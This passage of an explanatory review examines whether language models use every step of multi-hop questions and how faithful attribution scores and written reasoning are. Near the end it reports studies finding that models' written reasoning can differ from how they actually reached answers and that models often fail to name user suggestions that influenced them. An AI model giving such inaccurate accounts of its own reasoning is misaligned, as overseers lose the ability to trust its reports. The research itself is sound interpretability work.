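Some of these answers could be lucky guesses on comparison questions, where a model that has to guess would have a BNR of only 50%. Others probably come from memory, since the questions are about Wikipedia articles, which language models see in training. For HotpotQA, Tao and colleagues deleted only the sentences marked as supporting facts, so the rest of the paragraph may still contain the same information.

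They also found signs of such repetition in long documents. For each question in a sample from LongBench v2, a multiple-choice dataset, they removed a random stretch of 20% of the text, and did this three times. If every answer depended on a single place in the text, a correct answer would stay correct after all three removals with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%. Lucky guesses among the four options would raise this to about 61%. The three models' correct answers stayed correct all three times in 75 to 82% of cases.

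### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions so that a model would need every step. In one of their illustrations, the question asks for the museum that displays a manuscript by a certain man's son. They changed it as follows:

- They replaced the names in the question, the evidence and the answer with invented ones. The man became Evan Hale, the manuscript *Winter Letters* and the museum the Harbor Museum, so that a model could not recall the answer.
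- They split some facts in two. One new sentence says that *Winter Letters* is entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another says that the museum for entry E7 is the Harbor Museum. Neither sentence links the manuscript to the museum alone.
- They added complete paths to wrong answers. Evan Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in the West Museum. A model that looks for any manuscript in any museum now finds two, and has to check which author is the son.

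The researchers inserted new sentences written by language models into the existing passages and recorded where each fact was. They finalized the set of questions before running any deletion tests, so they could not pick questions that gave a high BNR. Human annotators checked 100 of the questions and found errors in two.

On the rebuilt questions, the models' BNR averaged 94.4%, compared with 27.4% on the originals, and the models still answered 68.5 to 83.5% of the questions correctly with the full text. BNR rose by about the same amount among questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so the increase doesn't come from counting different questions. On the rebuilt questions, about 6% of correct answers stayed correct when a step's evidence was deleted, compared with 90 to 93% when background text was deleted as a control.

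Tao and colleagues compared several versions of 73 questions to find out which changes mattered. The stricter competing paths differ from the right one only at the step under test, while the looser ones may go wrong at a later step. The earlier models include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

| Version of the question | Accuracy, six earlier models (%) | Accuracy, three current models (%) | BNR, three current models (%) |
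|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and rewritten evidence | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| Same, with looser competing paths | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| Same, with stricter competing paths | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Same, with both | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

The second row suggests that memory explains much of the low BNR on the originals. Invented names and rewritten evidence more than doubled the BNR but hardly changed the current models' accuracy. The models could evidently answer from the text when they couldn't recall the answer. The same version also included the split facts, which may have contributed to the increase in BNR.

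A model that used only the last step would have a BNR of about 41% on these 73 questions too. The 57.9% in the second row is higher but still well below 100%, so models could often do without some of the earlier steps. The competing paths removed most of the opportunities for such shortcuts.

A high BNR can also be misleading. Suppose a text contains the right path and two complete competing paths, and a model picks one of the three at random. It is right a third of the time. Deleting part of the right path leaves only the two wrong paths complete, so the model's BNR is 100%, even though its choice did not depend on the question. BNR is therefore informative only if the model's accuracy with the full text is well above chance. Accuracy was well above chance on the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, because each has at least one competing path per step, so choosing at random among the complete paths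 would be right at most a third of the time.

The evidence is weaker for another set, which Tao and colleagues built from documents of up to 575,000 tokens. Qwen 3.7 Max had a BNR of 96.5% there but answered only 26.9% of the questions correctly. Choosing at random between the right answer and the three planned wrong answers in the multiple-choice version would give 25%. Claude Opus 5 did far better, averaging 82.6%, but Tao and colleagues report deletion tests only for the same three models as before.

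### Asking about each step separately

Researchers can also test a step by turning it into a separate question. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) does this for 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA. For example, a model correctly answered 1999 when asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. When asked which film stars Schwarzenegger in that role, it answered *True Lies* instead of the correct *End of Days*.

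Three models each got at least one sub-question wrong in 49.8 to 60.4% of the cases where they answered the whole question correctly. Under more lenient marking, which accepts close matches such as an answer missing "from", the reported figures give a range of 38 to 49%.

Some of these failures aren't evidence of a skipped step. The second sub-question should be easier than the whole question, because it has the same answer and names the film, but one of the models, DFGN, missed it for 30% of the whole questions it had answered correctly. These errors look more like sensitivity to an unfamiliar form of question, as with the model that could find two dates but at first couldn't answer yes-or-no questions comparing them.

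Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, repeated the test with newer models, mainly Google's Gemma-3-27B. They gave the models only the two documents each question requires, and used translations so that the question and the documents could be in different languages. They also discarded every question the models could answer with a document missing.

The table shows two patterns. All the percentages for the 2020 models use exact matching.

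| | First part wrong and second right, as a share of correct whole answers | Both parts right, as a share of wrong whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three models tested by Tang and colleagues | 30–33% | 8–12% |
| Gemma, all in English | 7% | 14% |
| Gemma, English question, other languages in the documents | 12% | 11% |
| Gemma, all in Chinese | 16% | 18% |
| Gemma, Chinese question, other languages in the documents | 33% | 8% |

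The first pattern is most common for Chinese questions, at 33%. The models could not answer the questions with either document missing, at least before translation, which is evidence against the idea that Gemma ignored the first document in these cases and guessed from the second. Meng and colleagues also scored each token by occlusion and added up the scores for each document. For English questions, the first document received at least a third of the total. Its share was usually higher when Gemma missed the first sub-question than when it got everything right.

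The two documents' shares must add up to 100%, so a share of one third doesn't show that the first document had a large effect. Another test gives stronger evidence. In the cases where Gemma had missed the first sub-question, the researchers put extra documents between the original two. Extra documents on a topic similar to the first document's lowered Gemma's F1 on the whole question more than random ones did, which suggests that Gemma had not ignored the first document.

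So a model can depend on a document without being able to answer a direct question about it. It may use the information without identifying the intermediate person or film in a form it can write down, but finding traces of that entity would require looking inside the model. Another possible explanation is that Gemma answered some sub-questions in the wrong language. On whole questions in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, it did this more often when the documents were in other languages. If it did the same on sub-questions, it could have identified the right person and still received no credit.

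The other pattern is a failure to combine the answers to the two parts of a question. Gemma could answer both parts of up to 18% of the questions it got wrong. That maximum occurred when everything was in Chinese, and the highest rate with mixed languages was 11%. When the researchers gave the models the sub-questions in order, along with the models' own answers to them, the average F1 on these failures rose from 7.2 to 39.8, a larger gain than from telling the models to think step by step. The sub-question method only works if somebody has already written the sub-questions, so it is more useful for locating the difficulty than for removing it.

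Larger models have the same difficulty when they answer without a passage. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-step questions with four answer options each, and tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on them. When answering directly, the models chose the right final answer only about 60% of the time, even on questions where they got every step right separately. Corrected for guessing, this means they worked out the answer about 47% of the time. Writing out their reasoning first raised accuracy on these questions by about 22 points.

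Models can also identify how the steps fit together without being able to carry them out. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) gave models the sub-questions for MuSiQue and asked them to answer each one and mark which depends on which. GPT-5 scored an F1 of 98.1 on the dependencies but only 46.8 on the answers, though differences in wording may account for some of the gap. Liu and colleagues treat the result as a plan the model wrote, not as a record of its hidden reasoning.

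### Unnecessary or unused?

The main objection to deletion tests is that they measure whether evidence was necessary, not whether the model used it. Suppose a language model is asked where the author of *Thoughts on Machiavelli* was born. It uses a sentence in the passage to identify the author as Leo Strauss, then finds his birthplace. If that sentence is deleted, the model may still identify Strauss from its training data and give the same answer. The sentence was unnecessary, but the model used it when it was there. Similarly, when either of two pieces of evidence is enough, removing one doesn't change the output.

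BNR doesn't distinguish this model from one that never reads the sentence. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't show whether a model used a step internally. Trivedi and colleagues also concede that their test is unfair to a model that has already learned some of the facts but connects them properly. They add that a model may behave differently when given only part of the text than when given all of it.

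Other designs can separate these cases. For example, a passage might give two people's birthplaces and identify which of them wrote the book. The table compares three ways of answering, assuming each gives the right answer on the original passage.

| How the model answers | Sentence about the author deleted | Author swapped for the other person | Invented names, sentence about the author deleted |
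|---|---|---|---|
| Reads who the author is, and relies on memory only if the sentence is missing | Still right | Gives the new right answer | Has to guess |
| Always relies on memory for the author | Still right | Keeps the old answer | Has to guess, even with the full passage |
| Picks the first birthplace in the passage | Still right | Keeps the old answer | Same answer as with the full passage |

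Deletion alone gives the same result in every row. With invented names, the model in the top row depends on the sentence and the one in the bottom row doesn't. This is why the rebuilt MuSiQue questions are more informative than the originals. The passage also needs a second birthplace, because with only one, a model that had to guess would probably still be right. In Tao and colleagues' questions, complete competing paths also make a guess less likely to be right.

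Meng and colleagues discarded questions that a model could answer with a document missing, which is simpler because it needs no new text. But the remaining questions require every document only for the models used in the filtering, and another model may remember facts that those models didn't.

Trivedi and colleagues suggest having the model classify whether a text contains enough evidence to answer the question. A model that connects facts should detect when one is missing from the text, even if it could supply that fact from memory. Their test gives credit for an answer only if the model classifies both the full and the incomplete texts correctly. When they trained XLNet to do as well as it could without connecting facts, its F1 was 59.8 on the ordinary test and 40.7 on this one.

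A drawback of invented names and competing paths is that they change the task. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max answered most of the rebuilt questions correctly, so they can evidently connect facts when they have little else to go on. But this doesn't show how they answer the original questions, where memory and the passage usually agree. The swap in the third column of the table would test that better because it keeps the real names and changes only one fact. If the answer changes to match, the model used that fact. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have read the altered sentence but trusted its memory.

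## How accurate are the explanations themselves?

Nobody has an independent record of how a neural network reached its answer, so researchers can't check an explanation by comparing it with the truth. Instead, they use proxies, measurable properties that a faithful explanation ought to have, such as being useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A method can therefore look accurate by one proxy and inaccurate by another.

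### Taking words away

The most common proxies are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which became standard through *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets in which people marked the text that supports each answer. Both start from the $k$ words with the highest attribution scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when those words are missing, and sufficiency is the drop when they are the only words left:

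$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x \text{ without the top } k),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = F(x) - F(\text{only the top } k).$$

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives *The Mask of Fu Manchu* a probability of 0.90 as the earlier film, and an explanation picks out "earlier", "1932" and "2003". If hiding these three words lowers the probability to 0.50, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.40. If showing the model only these words gives a probability of 0.60, sufficiency is the drop from 0.90, which is 0.30.

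The second case is hard to interpret because more than 90% of the words in the text are missing. The question becomes four blanks, the word "earlier" and eight more blanks, and the passage becomes a long row of blanks with two years in it. The titles are also gone, so an extractive model could at most pick the blanks where a title used to be. BERT's pretraining hid 15% of the tokens, and fine-tuning on questions normally hides none, so neither prepared the model for such a text. If the probability falls, the cause could be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar form of the text.

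Strange texts can also make a model too confident. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a procedure that repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the model's prediction stays the same. Often only one or two words were left, and the model was as confident as before, although people did worse on the shortened texts. The leftover words would pass the sufficiency test perfectly, even though they explain almost nothing.

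Comprehensiveness also gives higher scores to methods that resemble it. With $k = 1$, it is the occlusion score of the top-ranked word. If both calculations use the same neutral token, no method can score higher than occlusion, because occlusion ranks first the word whose removal lowers the output most.

Some researchers use softer versions of the two measures, which keep or remove each token with a probability that depends on its attribution score. This avoids a sharp cutoff, but according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a method with higher average scores can keep more of the text, and its result may improve for that reason alone. For example, if two methods rank the words identically but their average scores are 0.6 and 0.3, the first keeps about twice as many words in the sufficiency test.

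### A comparison from 2020

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, combined several proxies. They tested explanations of BERT and two older types of network on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and judging the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets. They measured five properties:

- whether the high-scoring words match those that people marked;
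- whether the scores indicate how confident the model is;
- how much performance falls as more of the top-scoring words are hidden, from none to all in steps of 10%;
- whether two models with similar internal activity get similar explanations for the same text;
- whether two texts that produce similar activity in one model get similar explanations.

For BERT, the table gives the average of the five measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. "Gradient × input" multiplies the gradient at the real input by that input, and gives one score for each number in a token's embedding.

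| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Occlusion | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Gradient × input, averaged within each token | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient methods were best and occlusion worst, but the result depends heavily on how one combines the scores within a token. Averaging, which ranks words in the same order as summing, did badly. The L2 norm did well, which gives some independent support to Ray Choudhury and colleagues' decision to use it.

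However, this is weak evidence about faithfulness. One of the five measures is agreement with people, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using to measure faithfulness. On film reviews, random scores had a higher average than occlusion, so the average can't be a simple measure of accuracy. Atanasova and colleagues also did not test integrated gradients or any task where a model answers questions about a passage.

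### Passages that contradict the model's memory

Sun and colleagues found a way to tell where an answer came from without looking inside the model. The team, which includes Ray Choudhury and Augenstein from the 2022 study, posted the work in 2025, and a journal accepted it in March 2026.

The researchers first ask a language model a question without any passage. For example, the model answers "Newport" when asked where the football club Newport County is headquartered. They then ask again with a passage in which the club is headquartered in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and if it still answers "Newport", it relied on memory. They discard any passage that contains the remembered answer, because then the answer would not show whether the model used the passage or its memory.

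They use four arrangements of passages:

| Arrangement | What the passages claim | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| One conflicting passage | The club is in Ankara | "Ankara" came from the passage, "Newport" from memory |
| One irrelevant passage | A wrestling company is in Santiago | "Santiago" came from the passage, "Newport" from memory |
| Two conflicting passages | The club is in Ankara; the club is in Calgary | "Ankara" came from the first, "Calgary" from the second |
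| One irrelevant and one conflicting passage | The wrestling company is in Santiago; the club is in Ankara | "Santiago" came from the first, "Ankara" from the second |

They also swap the order of the two passages to separate the effect of a passage's position from that of its content.

The test covers five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models) and uses questions from four datasets. Passages in World Capital and CounterFact are a single short sentence. Those in Fakepedia and ConflictQA are much longer, averaging about 700 and 590 respectively. Sun and colleagues don't give a unit, but they are probably counting characters, since the World Capital average is 38 and a typical passage there, "The capital of Algeria is Sukhumi", has 33 characters. If so, even the long passages have only about 100 words each.

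### Choosing an attention head

Sun and colleagues compared four methods of scoring the words. Three are familiar: occlusion, integrated gradients, and the attention weights of one influential head in the last layer. They developed the fourth, MechLight, which also uses attention weights but chooses a head from any layer, based on how much that head favours the model's answer over the rival answer.

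Each head adds a vector $r$ to the running total from which the model computes its next token. For a candidate answer $a$, the model has a vector $W_a$, and the dot product $W_a \cdot r$ is the head's direct contribution to that answer's score. If the model answered from the passage, MechLight chooses the head with the largest

$$W_{\text{passage}} \cdot r - W_{\text{memory}} \cdot r.$$

For example, if one head adds 3 to the scores of both "Ankara" and "Newport", its difference is 0, because it has no effect on which one scores higher. Another head that adds 2 to "Ankara" and 0.5 to "Newport" has a difference of 1.5, so MechLight would choose it. This head's attention to each token when the model answers becomes that token's attribution score.

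MechLight needs both candidate answers in advance. The test provides them, but in ordinary use the answer the model would otherwise have given may be unknown. The method also does not account for later layers cancelling an attention head's contribution, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights do not necessarily show what influenced the output.

### Which method was most accurate?

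Sun and colleagues measured how well the five highest scores in the passage indicate whether the model used the passage or its memory, and which of two passages it used. The table shows what share of the uncertainty about the source these scores remove.

The other measure is how high the copied answer ranks among all the words. The result is 1 if "Ankara" has the highest score, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The figures summarise results across the different models and datasets.

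| | Passage or memory, one conflicting passage | Which of two passages | Rank of copied word, one conflicting passage | Rank of copied word, two conflicting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Occlusion | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 | Varies widely |
| Integrated gradients | About 9% | Lower | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Attention, last layer | About 9% | Lower | 0.147 | 0.162 |

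MechLight did best overall. Occlusion was slightly better at showing whether the model had used the passage or its memory when the two conflicted, but its results varied a great deal between models and datasets. Attention weights from the last layer did badly on everything. Integrated gradients revealed little about which source the model had used, but ranked the copied word almost as highly as MechLight did. Sun and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients has no value for making a model's use of a passage transparent, which seems too harsh given this last result.

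The percentages are more reliable as a ranking than as absolute amounts. To estimate the remaining uncertainty, Sun and colleagues look at the five cases with the most similar scores and count how many of those answers came from each source. Groups of five will often be lopsided by chance, so if both sources were equally common, even random scores would appear to remove about 17% of the uncertainty. The figure of about 9% is puzzling because it is lower than random scores should produce. A second measure, which trains a small classifier and tests it only on cases left out of its training, doesn't have this bias, and it ranked the methods similarly.

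All the methods became less accurate with longer passages. On ConflictQA, they often failed to place the copied answer among the ten highest-scoring tokens. In 50 failures examined from each dataset, the highest scores often went to words next to the answer, to common words and punctuation, or to question words such as "who". High scores for question words aren't clearly a mistake, since a model has to use the question to know what to copy.

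The methods' scores also depended on passage position. With two long passages, MechLight and attention tended to score the earlier one higher, even when the answer came from the later one. Occlusion and integrated gradients tended to score the later passage higher. Swapping the passages did not remove these biases. Even if a model is more sensitive to some positions than to others, its answer shows which passage it used, so a higher score for the other passage is misleading.

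### Would the usual proxies have found this?

Sun and colleagues also calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency for two of their models on two of the datasets, with one conflicting passage and with two, which gives eight comparisons between any two methods. Integrated gradients had better comprehensiveness than MechLight in seven of the eight, and MechLight had better sufficiency in five. But MechLight was better at revealing the source of the answer, so someone who chose between them by comprehensiveness would probably have chosen the wrong method for that purpose.

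These numbers may be unreliable. Sun and colleagues define both measures using the log-probability of the answer, but some of the reported drops are above 1,000. The log-probability of a short answer should not fall that far, so the calculation may have included the probability of other text.

### What follows for integrated gradients

Ray Choudhury and colleagues' alignment scores depended heavily on whether they used integrated gradients or occlusion. The newer test gives some reason to prefer occlusion, at least for finding out whether a model used its passage. But the alignment score depends on whether particular words stand out from the rest. That is closer to finding the copied word, a task on which integrated gradients did better than occlusion.

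The two studies also used integrated gradients differently. Sun and colleagues used 10 points on the path from the baseline to the input, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed for a good approximation. They also summed the scores within each token, whereas Ray Choudhury and colleagues used the L2 norm. These choices may explain some of the poor results. The models differed too, since Sun and colleagues tested generators, not encoders such as BERT. Their test can't show which of the 2022 results was right, but it is a good reason not to conclude from low integrated-gradients scores alone that a model skipped a step.

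A more basic limitation is that the test only involves copying. "Ankara" appears in just one place, so it is clear where the model got it. The question about the two films already contains the correct answer, so the model's answer doesn't show whether it used either date. That question also requires the model to link the dates to the right films and compare them, and the test has no equivalent steps.

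Sun and colleagues suggest extending the test to questions that need several pieces of evidence, by checking whether a method highlights all of them. This requires knowing which words the model actually used. When the model copies its answer from the text, the answer identifies the crucial word, but for a comparison we would have to assume that the model took the expected steps, which is what the explanation is meant to test.

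### When the passage and memory agree

The test also leaves out the most ordinary case, in which a passage repeats something the model already knows. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) created this case by fine-tuning three language models on documents about cybersecurity. They gave the models 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three from the training documents and three from documents kept out of training. They scored the passages with four methods, including ContextCite, and compared the rankings before and after fine-tuning.

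The rankings changed considerably. Trinh and colleagues measured agreement of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means an identical order and the top places count most. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.3, so the least stable rankings agreed little more than random ones would. TracLLM was among the least stable methods, although it was usually the best at finding passages the original model needed.

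The researchers also tried to use the scores to identify which passages the model had learned in training. They reasoned that if removing a relevant passage barely affects the answer, the model probably already knows its content. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

Proxies based on removal can't reveal this problem because they fail in the same cases as the methods. If a model already knows who wrote *Thoughts on Machiavelli*, occlusion gives the sentence about the author a score of zero, and comprehensiveness also indicates that the sentence didn't matter.

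Whether the zero is wrong depends on what the score should measure. Trinh and colleagues want a passage to get credit if it contains knowledge that supports the answer, even if the model could have done without it. The methods fail by that standard, but zero correctly measures the effect of removing the sentence, and a ranking should change if fine-tuning has changed what the model relies on. For checking reasoning steps, the more serious problem is that a model can use a sentence without needing it, which is also a problem for deletion tests.

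### A limit that mathematics sets

Better tests might help researchers choose between methods, but some failures come from how the methods work. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that integrated gradients, SHAP and similar methods can fail to improve on random guessing when used to infer how a model responds to changes in its input.

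The idea is easiest to see with a single input. Take a baseline of 0 and a real input of 1. Completeness requires the score to equal the change in the output between the two, so what happens near the real input makes no difference. Each of these three functions gets a score of 1:

| How the output changes as the input rises | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising the input slightly above 1 |
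|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 1 at the halfway point, then stays level | 0 | 1 | 1 | No effect |
| Rises to 1.5 at 0.75, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

You can't tell from the score alone which of these functions the model computes. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the argument to many inputs using another property, linearity. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score must depend only on its own function, so the argument for a single input still applies.

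For the general result, imagine a test that uses attribution scores to decide which of two kinds of behaviour a model has, such as whether or not it responds to a certain change. Specificity is the test's lowest chance of being right about any model of the first kind, and sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right about any model of the second kind. For every such test,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

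Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

The theorem requires a complete and linear method, an input that can vary continuously near its real value, and a baseline outside the range of changes being asked about. The possible models must also include functions that behave in any specified way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to hold for inputs that take many discrete values too, though they don't write out that proof. Taking the L2 norm of the scores afterwards doesn't avoid the problem, since it adds no information.

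To check whether real networks behave any better, they trained ten on each of eight datasets, five of tables, three of images and none of text. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising an input slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images.

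The theorem leaves several possibilities open:

- Attribution scores are accurate for linear models, where an input's effect is the same everywhere.
- Plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes.
- Occlusion is neither ruled out nor shown to be reliable, because its scores need not add up to the total change in the output.
- Integrated gradients may still be useful for particular trained models, since the theorem concerns the worst case. Ye and colleagues, for instance, used it to predict the behaviour of reading-comprehension models better than chance.

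Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question about the model and answering it by running the model on many changed inputs. If a tenth of the possible changes would reveal an effect, 22 random changes would reveal it about 90% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$. Detecting a small effect can take far more runs, about 20,000 in their example with ten inputs and over 90% sensitivity. For a comparison question, however, one well-chosen edit, such as replacing "earlier" with "later", tests the relevant behaviour directly.

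### Two conditions for a faithful score

A more recent proposal defines what an explanation method would have to achieve. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that the scores correctly predict the effects of a specified set of changes. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output and $\hat\Delta$ is the change that the scores predict, then

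$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \leq \xi$$

for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. Validity means that training has prepared the model for those changes, so that its response isn't just a reaction to strange input.

Occlusion always meets the agreement condition when words are hidden one at a time, because each word's score is the observed effect of hiding it. It can fail when two words are hidden together. If either word is enough to support the answer, each scores 0, even though hiding both changes the answer. Whether occlusion meets the validity condition depends on the model. BERT's pretraining included hidden words, but a generative model's training may never have included padding in the middle of a sentence.

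Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not guarantee either condition, and that it is better to build models to be interpretable from the start. Their team at Guide Labs trained one such model, Steerling-8B, so they have a stake in this conclusion. During training, they hid between 0% and 100% of the tokens and had the model reconstruct the missing ones. Because this training included texts with 90% of their words missing, a sufficiency test would be much easier to interpret. The model also passes part of its computation through a set of labelled concepts whose contributions to the output add up exactly. On average, its benchmark scores were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

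This approach can't help explain an existing model, and a model trained on blanks can still fill them in from memory.

### The words and the operation

Suppose a method met both conditions and correctly showed that a model's answer depended on "earlier", "1932" and "2003", and on nothing a reader would consider irrelevant. The comparison step needs these words, but the model could have used them in several ways. The table shows three operations and the film each would give as the earlier one. In each heading, the date of *The Mask of Fu Manchu* comes first.

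| What the model does with the dates | 1932 and 2003 | 2008 and 2003 | 1932 and 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the whole years | *The Mask of Fu Manchu* | *Blind Shaft* | *The Mask of Fu Manchu* |
| Compares only the first digits | *The Mask of Fu Manchu* | Has to guess | Has to guess |
| Compares only the last digits | *The Mask of Fu Manchu* | *Blind Shaft* | *Blind Shaft* (wrong) |

All three operations need both years and give the right answer with the original dates, so accurate word scores could be identical for all of them. Measuring interactions wouldn't distinguish the operations either, because in each case one date is useful only when the other is present. Pairwise attribution wouldn't distinguish them because all three link the two dates.

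The other columns show that changing the dates separates the three operations. But 2008 and 2003 would not reveal that a model compares last digits, and a researcher who hadn't thought of that possibility would have no particular reason to try 1932 and 1990.

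## Can written reasoning or a look inside the model show the steps?

A model that compares whole years and one that compares only their last digits could have identical word scores, even if those scores are accurate. A current language model might write "1932 is earlier than 2003" before it answers, and researchers can also search the network's internal states for signs of the comparison. Either could reveal a step that has no word of its own in the passage. But a model can write a step, or represent its result internally, without basing the answer on it. To find out whether the answer depends on the step, researchers still have to alter something and check whether the answer changes.

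### Correct steps that made no difference

Suppose a model writes down both films' dates, compares them correctly and names *The Mask of Fu Manchu*. The word "pre-Code", or information about the film from its training data, may already have led it to that answer. If so, the written steps would be true, but the model would have given the same answer without them.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give two reasons why a model's written reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer. First, a network does many calculations in parallel, while a text can only describe them one after another. They cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 36 and 59 partly from memorised patterns for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Second, a network often has several routes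 to the same answer. In one of their examples, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of the square root of 144 doesn't stop the model from answering 12.

They set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- each step makes a difference to the answer;
- the answer depends on the written reasons, and not on hidden ones;
- the steps include every factor that mattered;
- the reasoning is sound.

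The last condition, soundness, is strange because a model that compared the last digits of two years, and wrote that it had, would be faithfully describing bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues say for this reason that soundness is not a strict requirement, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

The main counterargument is that models need written steps to solve hard problems, so on those problems the steps do help produce the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen and want researchers to check it task by task. It is less likely to hold in reading tests, where comparing two dates in a short passage is easy enough that a model may not need to write anything.

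### Tracing an answer back through the written steps

Written steps can also hide the passage's influence. One question in the MoreHopQA dataset is how many letters come between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. The director in the passage is Martha Coolidge, so the answer is four (the letters "arth"). Once a model has written "Martha", the passage's direct effect on the answer will be small, as it is when a model has already copied film dates into its reasoning.

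Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass the credit back through the model's own sentences. Their method, CAGE, starts with any ordinary attribution method and scores how much each sentence the model wrote depends on every earlier sentence, including its own. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores for each written sentence add up to 1. If $A_{ti}$ is the scaled score of sentence $i$ for written sentence $t$, the total influence of prompt sentence $j$ on $t$ is

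$$Y_{tj} = A_{tj} + \sum_i A_{ti} Y_{ij},$$

where the sum covers the sentences that the model wrote before $t$.

For example, suppose the answer gets 0.8 of its score from the written step that names Martha, 0.2 from the question and nothing directly from the passage. The step gets 0.9 from the passage and 0.1 from the question. The passage's total influence on the answer is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, and the question's is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$.

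To test the rankings, Walker and Ewetz deleted the prompt's sentences one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the probability of the model's original output. A good ranking should make this probability fall quickly, which gives a small area under the probability curve. The table shows the areas on MoreHopQA for two of the five attribution methods they tried.

| Area under the curve (lower is better) | Llama 3 8B, direct scores | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen3 8B, direct scores | Qwen3 8B, CAGE |
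|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of sentences | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |

CAGE improved all five methods on both models, but the choice of method mattered more. Occlusion without CAGE did better than integrated gradients with it, although the test favours occlusion because both work by deleting sentences. The test checks only the ranking of the prompt's sentences, so it provides no direct evidence that CAGE traced the right path through the sentences the model generated.

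Scaling the scores to add up to 1 also means that all the credit eventually reaches the prompt, even if the model answered from memory. If a model had memorised both films' dates, CAGE would still divide all the credit for the answer among the prompt's sentences. Like ContextCite's formula, CAGE can't represent a comparison that needs two dates together.

### Do models know what they relied on?

A simpler approach is to ask the model. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions along with information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a passage. The models had to end each response with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none".

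The researchers then removed the information and collected four new answers. They counted the information as influential if the model had originally given the answer it pointed to, but gave that answer at most once in the four new attempts. They counted it as non-influential if the model had originally given a different answer, or if it still gave the same answer in at least three of the new attempts. They left out cases where the model repeated the answer exactly twice.

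A model can make two kinds of error here. An omission is a failure to name influential information, and a false attribution is naming information that made no difference. The overall measure is

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{omission rate} + \text{false-attribution rate}}{2},$$

so a model that always names the information, never names it or decides at random scores 0.50. The table gives some of the results for users' suggestions on 1,708 questions.

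| | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 0.54 |
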